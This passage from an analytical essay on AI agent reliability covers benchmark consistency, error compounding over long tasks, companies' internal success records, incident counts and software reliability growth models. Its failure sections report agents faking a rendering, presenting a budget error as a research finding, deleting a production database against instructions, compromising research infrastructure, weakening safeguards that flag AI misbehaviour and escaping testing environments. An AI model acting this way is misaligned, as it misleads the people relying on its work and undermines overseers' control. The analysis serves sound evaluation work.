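| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60% | 0.80 | 54% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 80% | 0.83 | 74% | 85% |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Their scores do show this, but they designed the scores so that better accuracy wouldn't raise them automatically. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, outcome consistency on τ-bench rose by only 0.03, while the chance of succeeding twice in a row rose from 54% to 74%. Reliability therefore improved a lot if it means the probability of doing the task correctly.

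Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss this objection in *New Paper*, their announcement of the study. They write that accuracy is about how often an agent fails, while reliability is about the nature of the failures. They accept that the distinction would stop mattering at high enough accuracy, which they put at three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) for high-stakes autonomous work. They also concede that reliability might be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their scores would reach 100% in three years, though they expect each further nine to be as hard to gain as the last.

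Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but often did worse when researchers reworded the instructions. On GAIA, agents kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy when the questions were rephrased, and the agent with the highest overall score kept 77%. Someone who tests an agent with one carefully worded instruction may therefore get a better result than colleagues who phrase the same request in their own way.

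The most accurate GAIA agent's confidence gave users little help in predicting which tasks it would solve. Given one success and one failure, it had been more confident about the success only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average confidence could still be close to its actual success rate.

The researchers used one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and a different scaffold could change these results. They also found that agents on GAIA could reach the answers through a file left in the task folder and copies of the benchmark online. They closed these routes for the final version.

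### Success on longer tasks

GAIA and τ-bench don't sort tasks by how long they take a person. Khanal and colleagues did this with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, attempted each task three times under each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 completed runs. The table gives the success rate on a single attempt with the simpler scaffold:

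| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on the shortest tasks but fourth on the longest, so choosing a model for long work based on a short test would have led to the wrong choice. The drop in scores also depended on the kind of work. On a scale that gives credit for finished parts of a task, software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25.

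Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster with task length than independent errors would predict. Treating a long task as four short ones, they calculate that Qwen3 30B should have solved 33% of the 30-to-120-minute tasks, but it solved 22%. However, eight of the ten models beat the prediction from the same calculation, including DeepSeek V3, which solved 85% against a predicted 74%. The decline is even gentler when length is measured by how long the tasks take people. The longest tasks take at least 24 times as long as the shortest, so a constant hazard, or chance of failure per minute, would have cut the average success rate from 76% to well under 1%, but it fell only to 52%. This agrees with METR's data, in which the fitted hazard falls as tasks get longer.

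The paper recommends splitting long tasks into short ones and estimates that this would raise DeepSeek V3's success rate by 13 percentage points, but that figure compares a single short task with a whole long one. If a long task were split into four short pieces that all had to succeed, the success rate would be 0.929 to the fourth power, or 74%, which is lower than the 80% the model achieves without splitting. Splitting helps if someone checks each piece and reruns the failures.

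### Signs of a run breaking down

In some long runs, an agent stops making sensible progress and starts repeating itself or contradicting what it found earlier. Khanal and colleagues call this a meltdown and try to detect it from the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of calls that went to each tool. The entropy ranges from 0 bits when all five calls go to one tool to 2.3 bits when each goes to a different tool. They count a meltdown as beginning when the entropy is rising and passes 1.711 bits, which takes at least four different tools in five calls.

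By this measure, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 4% of runs on the shortest tasks and 19% on the longest, typically around step 17. MiniMax M2.5's rate rose from 4% to 13%. No other model exceeded 4% on the longest tasks, yet these two had the best partial-credit scores on those tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control. It seems at least as likely that the measure counts varied work as meltdowns. An agent that reads a file, runs a test, searches the web and edits the code would cross the threshold, while one stuck repeating the same call would have an entropy of zero.

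How far a run gets before it ends is easier to interpret. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended without completing the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. These early failures probably come more from tasks being hard from the start than from errors accumulating over hours.

The second scaffold added a scratchpad where the agent could save notes, which it was then shown at every turn. On tasks over 30 minutes, Khanal and colleagues count six of the ten models as worse with the scratchpad and four as unchanged. Kimi K2.5 and Mistral 24B had the largest losses (0.14 and 0.13 on the partial-credit scale). The limits on each run may partly explain these results, because saving a note used up a step and rereading a growing list of notes used up the allowance of 120,000 input tokens (pieces of text). A better memory system or higher limits might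 improve the results.

### Does the hazard rise during a run?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) marked each step as nine models worked through artificial tasks with known right answers, such as keeping account balances or applying a series of edits to a string. In the most agent-like task, the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at every link. Seven of the nine models always succeeded on chains of two links, but on chains of 16, the best model succeeded only 33% of the time. All the rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 trials each. If so, Qwen2.5-72B's 13% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 38%. The models are also old or small, and the three commercial ones were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

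The best-fitting curve was geometric in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, meaning that the success rate was *p* to the power *n*, where *p* is the per-step reliability and *n* is the number of steps. Mittal then used an average per-step reliability of 61% to project success rates of 42% for 8 steps and 24% for 100. These can't come from the formula, which gives 2% for 8 steps at that reliability. A success rate of 42% over 8 steps needs a per-step reliability of 90%, and 24% over 100 steps needs 98.6%. Mittal may have averaged separate projections for widely differing models and tasks, in which case nearly all the success at 100 steps would come from the few combinations that were almost perfect. The projections are therefore a poor guide to any particular agent.

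Mittal also reports that the hazard rises during a run, based on a fall in average accuracy per step from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. But a hazard rate counts only runs that have not yet failed, and this average appears to include steps taken after the first error. In a running balance, one mistake can make every later balance wrong. If an agent had a constant 5% chance of error at each step and never repaired one, it would be right at step 5 in 77% of runs and at step 25 in only 28%, even though the hazard stayed the same.

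Mittal gave models the same operations with the full history, with a shortened history, or all in one message. Compared with the full history, shortening it made success fall faster as the number of steps grew, while putting everything in one message left the rate of decline about the same. For these tasks, the decline seems to depend more on the number of dependent steps than on the length of the text. Cutting an agent's history to save money could make the agent less reliable.

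### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, avoided the problem with Mittal's average. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked them to look up a word at each turn and add its number to a running total. They marked a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total properly, even when that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the turns went on. Qwen3 32B, the best model in this part of the study, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

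To find out why accuracy fell over long runs, the researchers edited the models' earlier answers. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone lowered it somewhat. The more wrong answers they inserted, the lower it fell. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to continue text in the same pattern. Larger models coped better with long histories but not with their own errors. Thinking models, which reason before answering, were largely unaffected.

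Later work is less encouraging about reasoning. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed failed attempts at eight reasoning tasks to 11 models, and performance dropped by 10% to 20%. New attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old mistakes, even when the model had correctly identified the earlier attempt as wrong. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), reasoning models were more accurate than others but also did worse after earlier mistakes. However, those mistakes occurred naturally, and a hard problem can produce both early and late errors without one causing the other. Sinha and colleagues inserted errors deliberately, which gives better evidence that early errors cause later ones, but only for simple arithmetic.

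The effect of an earlier error also varies by model and task. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares accuracy on each problem with and without an earlier wrong answer in the conversation. The correlation was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem in a clean test was a poor predictor of its accuracy after a mistake. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that the model wrote out and increased by one each turn stayed accurate, even in the same family of Qwen3 models that failed at running totals. An agent may avoid much of the decline if it keeps its current position written out and has little to work out at each step.

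Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small inaccuracies build up in a model's attention mechanism, which draws on earlier text, until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong answer. Their two-parameter formula fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 well on several repetitive tasks. If the same thing happens over a long agent run, the chance of an error at each step could rise even when the agent has made no visible errors so far.

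Agents recover from many errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using desktop programs and websites. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents fixed 725 (52%) without help, often within a few steps. Recovering from one error could help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. But agents rarely recovered in Mittal's runs, perhaps because a wrong balance looks like any other number, whereas clicking the wrong button usually changes something on the screen.

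The way a scaffold presents an error may matter too. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), agents rejected a wrong claim more often when it appeared in a message from someone else than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning. This suggests that the model could have caught some of the errors it left uncorrected. Telling agents to distrust themselves didn't consistently help.

### How a hazard can rise within runs and fall across tasks

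The hazard can rise within each run and still fall in METR's data, because METR compares tasks that differ in difficulty as well as length. In the earlier example, half the tasks are familiar, with a half-life of 60 hours, and half are unfamiliar, with a half-life of 3 hours. In this version, every run also becomes riskier as it continues, following a Weibull curve with a *k* of 1.5.

| Hour of the task | Chance of failing in that hour: unfamiliar task | Familiar task | All runs still correct |
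|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 3rd | 27% | 0.4% | 11% |
| 11th | 48% | 0.7% | 1% |

The hazard rises steadily in both kinds of run, but the combined hazard drops to 1% as the unfamiliar tasks fail and drop out. A researcher who had only pass rates at different lengths would see the combined hazard rise briefly and then fall.

The choice of units can have the same effect even when difficulty doesn't vary. Experiments inside a run measure task length in steps, while METR measures it in human time. Suppose a task that takes a person 16 times as long needs only 4 times as many steps. The number of steps then grows with the square root of human time, and a *k* of 1.5 measured in steps becomes 0.75 measured in human time, which is within the range Hamilton found for leading models. Nobody has shown that steps grow at this rate, but tasks that take people a long time can take agents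 few steps, as with the document tasks that took people most of an hour and agents 4 to 8 calls.

The 1% in the last row applies only to runs in which everything is still correct after ten hours. In this example, 52% of runs have already gone wrong by then, and many of those could still be running. An overseer therefore has to check the work so far, because lasting ten hours doesn't show that a run is safe. Even if the work is correct, an agent on an unfamiliar task has nearly an even chance of failing in the next hour.

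### Rare failures and multi-day runs

Running a task five times will usually reveal serious inconsistency, but it can easily miss rare failures. An agent that fails half the time has only a 3% chance of passing all five runs, while one that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance. Over all 130 runs on the cleaned τ-bench tasks, the agent with the 1% failure rate would still have a 27% chance of showing no failures. Grading errors also make failure rates this low hard to measure, since nearly half of the original airline tasks contained mistakes.

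Longer runs also tend to be repeated fewer times. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave agents 12 to 24 hours per run to improve on existing methods in five machine learning projects. A GPT-5 agent tried each project three times and beat the existing methods in one of the 15 runs. That run also beat the published paper's solution, which the researchers had withheld from the agent. The agent was clearly capable of excellent work, but 15 runs are too few to establish how often it would succeed. If the runs are treated as independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%.

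Khanal and colleagues stopped each run after at most 70 steps, and Mittal's longest tasks had 32 steps. An agent that works for several days may take thousands of steps while people change the files and the instructions.

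## Agents in real use: success records and incident reports

Companies that build agents also use them for their own work, and some now publish how often the agents succeed. Staff choose the tasks because they need the results, so these records reflect ordinary delegation more closely than benchmarks do. The records are also messier, because the mix of tasks changes from month to month and nobody checks every outcome.

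### OpenAI's records of its own research

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026. It covers tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI agent acting as a classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a definite outcome, and its chart leaves out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It sorted the tasks by estimates of how long they would have taken a person, whereas most of METR's task times were measured.

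Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes could change the success rate considerably. If 20 of every 100 tasks have an uncertain outcome and the agent succeeds on 46% of the other 80, or about 37 tasks, its success rate over all 100 could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it left out. Abandoned sessions probably leave less evidence than finished ones, and if so, the published rates are somewhat too high.

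A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, took the data up to October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The second band covers tasks about twice as long as the first. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, doubling its length would square the success rate, so the rate should have dropped from 46% to 21% in October and from 23% to 5% in March. The actual drops were much smaller. METR's benchmark data show the same gradual decline, so it isn't limited to tasks that METR designed.

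The kind of task mattered more to agents' success than how long it would take a person. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

These differences also make the trend hard to interpret. An agent would succeed on 38.5% of its tasks if a quarter were monitoring and the rest were the harder kind of coding. If half were monitoring, it would succeed on 52% without being any better at either kind of task. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so some of the rise since March could come from people learning which jobs agents can do. That part of the rise would still benefit the people delegating, but not a new user who hasn't learned this yet.

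### How much help the agents had

An agent that doesn't finish a task alone hasn't necessarily failed it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* summarizes Udinmwen (2026) and describes the 25% success rate on coding as a 75% failure rate, but the 75% includes any tasks that the agent completed after a researcher stepped in.

There may be many of these. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, they must have completed more than 70% with or without help. (The two reports used different methods, so this is only a rough guide.)

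The agents' unattended success rate depends on how many of the interventions were rescues. Some interventions save a run that was going wrong, while others only speed it up or add a request the researcher forgot to make. Unattended, the agents would have succeeded on 35% of the tasks if every intervention was a rescue, and on over 70% if none was. OpenAI could narrow this range by having researchers leave a random sample of runs alone and counting how many succeed.

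Researchers can't be watching most of their agents' work closely. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. The 46 hours are total running time, so they don't show how long a task the agents can complete, or how long any one agent ran before somebody looked at it.

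The researchers seem to value agents highly despite the failures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents. In interviews, researchers also criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". Both views make sense if researchers can discard bad work with little effort. An agent that succeeds on fewer than half of its tasks can be very useful to an expert who checks its results, but still be unfit to run unsupervised.

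Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The share is weighted by how long the work would take people. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because an agent could lead a quarter of the work and still need correcting on most of it.

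### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam estimated the horizon of agents in real research, meaning how long a task they can do at 80% reliability. He used OpenAI's data and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document Google published to describe the model and its tests. His central estimate for OpenAI was about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google was about 9 minutes. He compared these with a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times the OpenAI estimate and 177 times the Google one.

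Naam's 12 minutes for OpenAI looks like a fair reading of the data, because it lies between the 80% horizons from two rough curve fits. Both fits assume that every task takes the time at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the two-to-four-hour band and 5 hours 40 minutes for the four-to-eight-hour band. A log-logistic curve through October's 46% and 35% has a slope of 0.66, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A Weibull curve through the same two points gives an 80% horizon of 10 minutes.

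But it is also an extrapolation, because both points come from tasks of more than two hours. If October's success rate on the longer band had been 30% instead of 35%, the log-logistic curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than twice as long, even though the agents had done worse. METR's curves have a similar quirk, as its altered results for Opus 4.6 showed.

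The same problem affects Naam's argument that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmarks would predict. Fitting a curve to the two bands above gives a 50% horizon that rises from 51 minutes in March to 133 minutes in October, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Success rates rose a great deal in both bands, but the 80% horizon barely moves because the fitted slope drops from 1.0 to 0.66. Two points per month are a weak basis for estimating that slope, and data on shorter tasks would be better evidence than a fitted curve.

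Whether the horizon is 9, 12 or 16 minutes also matters little, because all three fall in the range where Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely changes.

### Replies to Naam

Naam's benchmark figure is more doubtful than his internal ones. He derived it from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, by converting them into METR horizons. At the fivefold ratio in METR's 2025 study, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 134 hours, or more than three working weeks. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra is about one working week. METR had already said in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the converted figure is well above the range where anyone could check it.

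The objections Naam lists include the possibilities that this index isn't the ideal measure and that Anthropic is far ahead of its rivals. If the best model on 1 September was Anthropic's, comparing it with the results of OpenAI staff using OpenAI's agents would exaggerate the gap. Naam also compares each company's results with its own models, which lowers the ratios to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. If the internal horizons are the same 12 and 9 minutes, these ratios imply benchmark horizons of between 6 and 7 hours. This version of his argument is much stronger because it doesn't depend on which company leads.

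Part of the remaining gap may exist because the estimates describe people with different knowledge of the code. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers who knew the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher with similar knowledge to the maintainers, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might take a METR contractor between 1 hour and 3 hours 36 minutes. Adjusting for this difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold, whereas the systematic timing errors that ErnestScribbler tested within METR's data change horizons by a factor of only about 2.3.

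The third objection Naam lists is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault that is really in someone else's system, or to find an effect that isn't there. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but real users don't know which ones they are. Their effect on the 80% horizon can be large. This table takes October's two success rates, assumes that a fixed share of tasks is impossible at every length, and refits the log-logistic curve to the rest:

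| Share of tasks that are impossible | 80% horizon on the others |
|---|---|
| None | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 44 minutes |
| 30% | 78 minutes |

No one has published the true share. A share of 30% would lengthen the horizon almost fivefold. Together with the difference in human times, that could explain the whole model-matched gap, but it would fall far short of explaining a 133-fold gap. A useful test would be to give skilled people a sample of the same requests, without letting them ask for clarification, and count how many they complete.

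Changes in what people delegate can bias the comparison in either direction. People who learn what agents are good at will give them more suitable work, which raises the success rate. People who come to trust agents will also give them harder work, which lowers it. OpenAI's September report found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over the year. If tasks within each time band also became harder, the agents improved more than the success rates show.

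METR's benchmarks and OpenAI's records could both be accurate. The benchmarks measure well-specified work that a program can score, and Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found agents weaker at work that needs judgment. OpenAI's internal records cover whatever work busy people hand over. Naam's short horizons are the safer starting point for someone deciding what to delegate, at least until they know which of their tasks resemble monitoring a training run.

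### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested agents on work its staff do regularly and held them to the standard it expects of employees. In its October round, six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, had about as much context as a new hire would get, and made one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

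The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The 65% doesn't show how many tasks an agent can complete, since an agent could meet 65% of the requirements on every task and finish none of them properly.

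In the November round, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again tested six models, including newer ones. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index, but none met the employee standard.

Agents can do some of Epoch's work. Before the October results, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once agents can do them makes agents look worse than they are across the whole job. METR's tests have a similar bias, because METR says in its January note that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. An employer who wants an overall success rate needs to include easy tasks in proportion to how often they come up.

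The sample is also small, with eleven tasks and one attempt at each. An agent that meets the standard on one task in five would have about a 9% chance of failing all eleven. Epoch's result is good evidence against handing over these jobs entirely, but it gives little indication of how much agents still need to improve.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents against a comparable standard, that of paying clients, on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether each agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent at the benchmark's release scored 2.5%.

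Fable 5's result is a sixfold improvement, and the agents also had better tools than before. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they could use more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent criticised the work so that the first could revise it. Even so, the client would have had reason to reject about five in six of the best agent's projects.

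A project's price may not help a client decide whether to hand it to an agent. According to the METR note, a job's pay didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance software jobs. Since pay should roughly follow the hours involved, this is another sign that length predicts success less well for some kinds of real work than for METR's tasks.

### Failures in detail

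Individual cases are the best evidence of what agents' failures were like, since success rates show only how often they happened. Some of the most instructive cases are minor failures that reviewers caught.

In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. No data was lost, and Epoch's staff found the mistake because they were grading the work. A reader who saw only the write-up could have believed a false result and built on it.

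A GPT-5.5 agent working on a Remote Labor Index project faked a rendering, a picture that is supposed to be generated from a 3D model. According to The Decoder, catching the fake required opening the model and inspecting its geometry. A client who used the misleading picture in a brochure might only be embarrassed, but someone who used the 3D file for manufacturing could waste money.

Other failures are severe and obvious. When Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against explicit instructions, people were using the system and were bound to notice. But by the time anyone notices such a failure, the damage is done. It therefore calls for limits on what the agent can access, whereas the faked rendering calls for a closer look at the finished work.

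OpenAI has reported failures that affected more than one task. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that provides isolated environments for training models. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. The September report doesn't describe how OpenAI discovered the compromise or how long the agents had gone unnoticed. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

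The financial cost of these events is hard to estimate, but the company evidently considered the problem serious, since it stopped training its main product for two weeks. One failure also delayed every project that depended on the shared service, including those whose own agents had made no errors.

In October, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. This kind of failure can do harm beyond its immediate effects. If nobody notices it, the safeguards miss later failures too, and the company's records show fewer problems because fewer are detected.

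### Why incidents rarely give a failure rate

In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general said were at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped testing environments. The failure rate can't be calculated from that count without the number of runs. If the agents had made 10,000 runs, 80 escapes would be a rate of 0.8%, while in 10 million runs the rate would be 8 in a million. For many jobs, an overseer might reasonably refuse an agent with the first rate and accept one with the second.

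Running time gives a sense of how large the missing number might be. If 1,000 researchers each ran 5.7 agent-workdays a day, they would accumulate 570,000 agent-workdays in 100 days, and eighty incidents would be one for about every 7,100 agent-workdays. This is only an illustration, because the escapes were from testing environments, where the number of runs may differ greatly from that in daily research.

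Incident counts can rise without agents becoming less reliable. OpenAI's agents ran for about 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August and 5.7 per researcher in October. At a constant failure rate per hour, that increase would produce around 80% more incidents. Better monitoring also raises the count by finding failures that would previously have been missed, so a company that starts monitoring more closely can appear to have a worse problem than one that doesn't monitor at all.

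An incident still proves that a failure is possible under the conditions in which it happened. If an agent deletes a database after being told not to delete data, that one case shows that the instruction doesn't reliably prevent deletion. When the harm is irreversible, this may justify a restriction even if the failure rate is unknown. But a delegator can't tell from one incident whether an agent is 99% or 99.9% reliable.

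To let readers estimate failure rates from its incident reports, a company would also have to publish the number of attempts, sorted by type of task and how much access the agent had. OpenAI already has much of this information, since it counts sessions and running time and sorts tasks by type. A single total for all runs would be less helpful, because millions of harmless requests to explain code would hide a high failure rate among the few runs that could delete something.

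### Failures that count as successes

Success records include the number of attempts, which incident reports lack, but they usually count a failure as a success if nobody notices it. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of its tasks and the classifier mistakes one in ten of its failures for a success. The recorded rate would be 46%, the same as OpenAI's October figure for two-to-four-hour tasks. A classifier can also mistake successes for failures, so the published figure could be too high or too low. But an agent that falsely reports success, or produces work that only looks right, causes errors that raise the rate.

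This bias matters more at high reliability. In the customer-service runs that Advani studied, 36% of failures were false successes. If the same share of an agent's failures went unnoticed, an agent that failed 16 of every 1,000 tasks would have only about 10 failures on record, and its success rate would appear to be 99% instead of 98.4%. That share may also grow as agents improve, if obvious failures are the easiest to fix.

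An agent can appear to be improving because some of its recent failures haven't been found yet. Suppose it fails on 4% of its tasks every month, and people find half of those failures in the month they occur and the rest over the next three months. The latest month will always show 98% success, while months more than three months old will show 96%. The failure rate will seem to have halved recently, even though it hasn't changed. A fair comparison allows the same amount of time for finding each month's failures.

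OpenAI released a collection of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. It revised 14 others that day and made more fixes later in the month, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI had released this work openly, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, whereas an internal report with a wrong number may have only one reader, who has no particular reason to check it.

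A company could estimate how many failures it misses by having someone redo or closely inspect a random sample of finished tasks, including those that looked fine. If inspectors found 4 failures among 200 tasks recorded as successes, the best estimate would be that 2% of recorded successes were actually failures. An agent with a recorded success rate of 99% would then have an estimated true success rate of about 97%.

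## Software reliability growth models: what testing and repair can achieve

A company that inspects its agent's finished work learns how often the agent fails, and it can use each failure to improve the agent. Software engineers have spent half a century studying how quickly such repairs make programs more reliable. Their reliability growth models use a record of failures and repairs to predict how reliable a program will be after more failures are found and repaired. METR's curves, by contrast, show success rates at different task lengths for an agent that doesn't change.

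### Test, fail, repair

*Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) dates the first growth model for software to 1972, when Jelinski and Moranda, and separately Shooman, proposed it. The model depends on the difference between a failure, the wrong behaviour a user sees, and a fault, the defect that causes it. Testers run the program on realistic work until it fails. Programmers find and remove the fault, and the testers continue until the next failure. If the repairs work, the gaps between failures get longer, and a growth model extends that trend into the future.

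Musa, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, argued in 1975 that the gaps between failures should be measured in execution time, the time the program spends running, because a program can't fail when it isn't running. For agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) suggests using task-hours or tool calls. Hours in a growth model are therefore hours of operation, not the human hours that METR uses to measure task length.

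The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that a program starts with *N* faults, that each is equally likely to cause the next failure, and that programmers remove each fault perfectly the first time it causes a failure. The failure rate is then proportional to the number of faults left. With 100 faults that each cause a failure once per 100 hours, the program starts at 1 failure per hour, and every repair lowers the rate by 0.01.

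### Two growth curves

Goel and Okumoto published a smooth version of this staircase in 1979. The expected number of failures by time *t* is

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))

where *a* is the number of failures that would ever occur and *b* is the rate at which each remaining fault shows itself. The slope of this curve is the failure intensity, the expected number of failures per hour at a given moment, and it equals *ab* e^(−*bt*).

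Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, proposed a curve that keeps rising:

*m*(*t*) = (1/*θ*) ln(1 + *λ*₀*θt*)

Here *λ*₀ is the starting intensity, and the intensity at time *t* is *λ*₀ / (1 + *λ*₀*θt*). Each repair lowers the intensity by the same amount in the Goel–Okumoto model, but by about the same percentage of its current value, set by *θ*, in the Musa–Okumoto model. Later repairs in the Musa–Okumoto model therefore lower it by less and less, and the total number of failures has no limit.

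Both models treat failures as a Poisson process, the standard description of events that arrive at random. If the expected number of failures in some period is *q*, the chance of having none is e^(−*q*). The probability of finishing a mission of length *x* after testing for time *t* is therefore

*R*(*x* | *t*) = e^(−[*m*(*t* + *x*) − *m*(*t*)])

as *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) sets out for the Goel–Okumoto case.

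Suppose a program fails once per hour when testing starts and 0.135 times per hour after 200 hours. A Goel–Okumoto curve with *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.01 passes through both rates, and so does a Musa–Okumoto curve with *λ*₀ = 1 and *θ* = 0.032. At 200 hours they also agree that the program would get through an 8-hour run about 35% of the time. They disagree about how much more testing it needs:

| Success required on an 8-hour run | Total testing, Goel–Okumoto | Total testing, Musa–Okumoto |
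|---|---|---|
| 50% | 240 hours | 330 hours |
| 90% | 430 hours | 2,300 hours |
| 99% | 660 hours | 25,000 hours |
| 99.9% | 890 hours | 250,000 hours |

For 99% success, the expected number of failures during the run has to fall to 0.01005. On the Goel–Okumoto curve, that number is 7.69 × e^(−0.01*t*), which reaches 0.01005 after 664 hours of testing. On the Musa–Okumoto curve, the failure intensity after long testing is close to 31/*t* and has to fall to about 0.00126 per hour, which takes about 25,000 hours. Each additional nine of reliability adds another 230 hours of testing under Goel–Okumoto and multiplies the total testing time by ten under Musa–Okumoto.

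The first curve implies 86 failures in the first 200 hours and the second implies only 63, so a tester who had counted the failures would notice the difference. But a Musa–Okumoto curve adjusted to give 86 failures and the same intensity at 200 hours still needs about 22,600 hours, so matching the failure counts doesn't eliminate the gap between the two curves' predictions.

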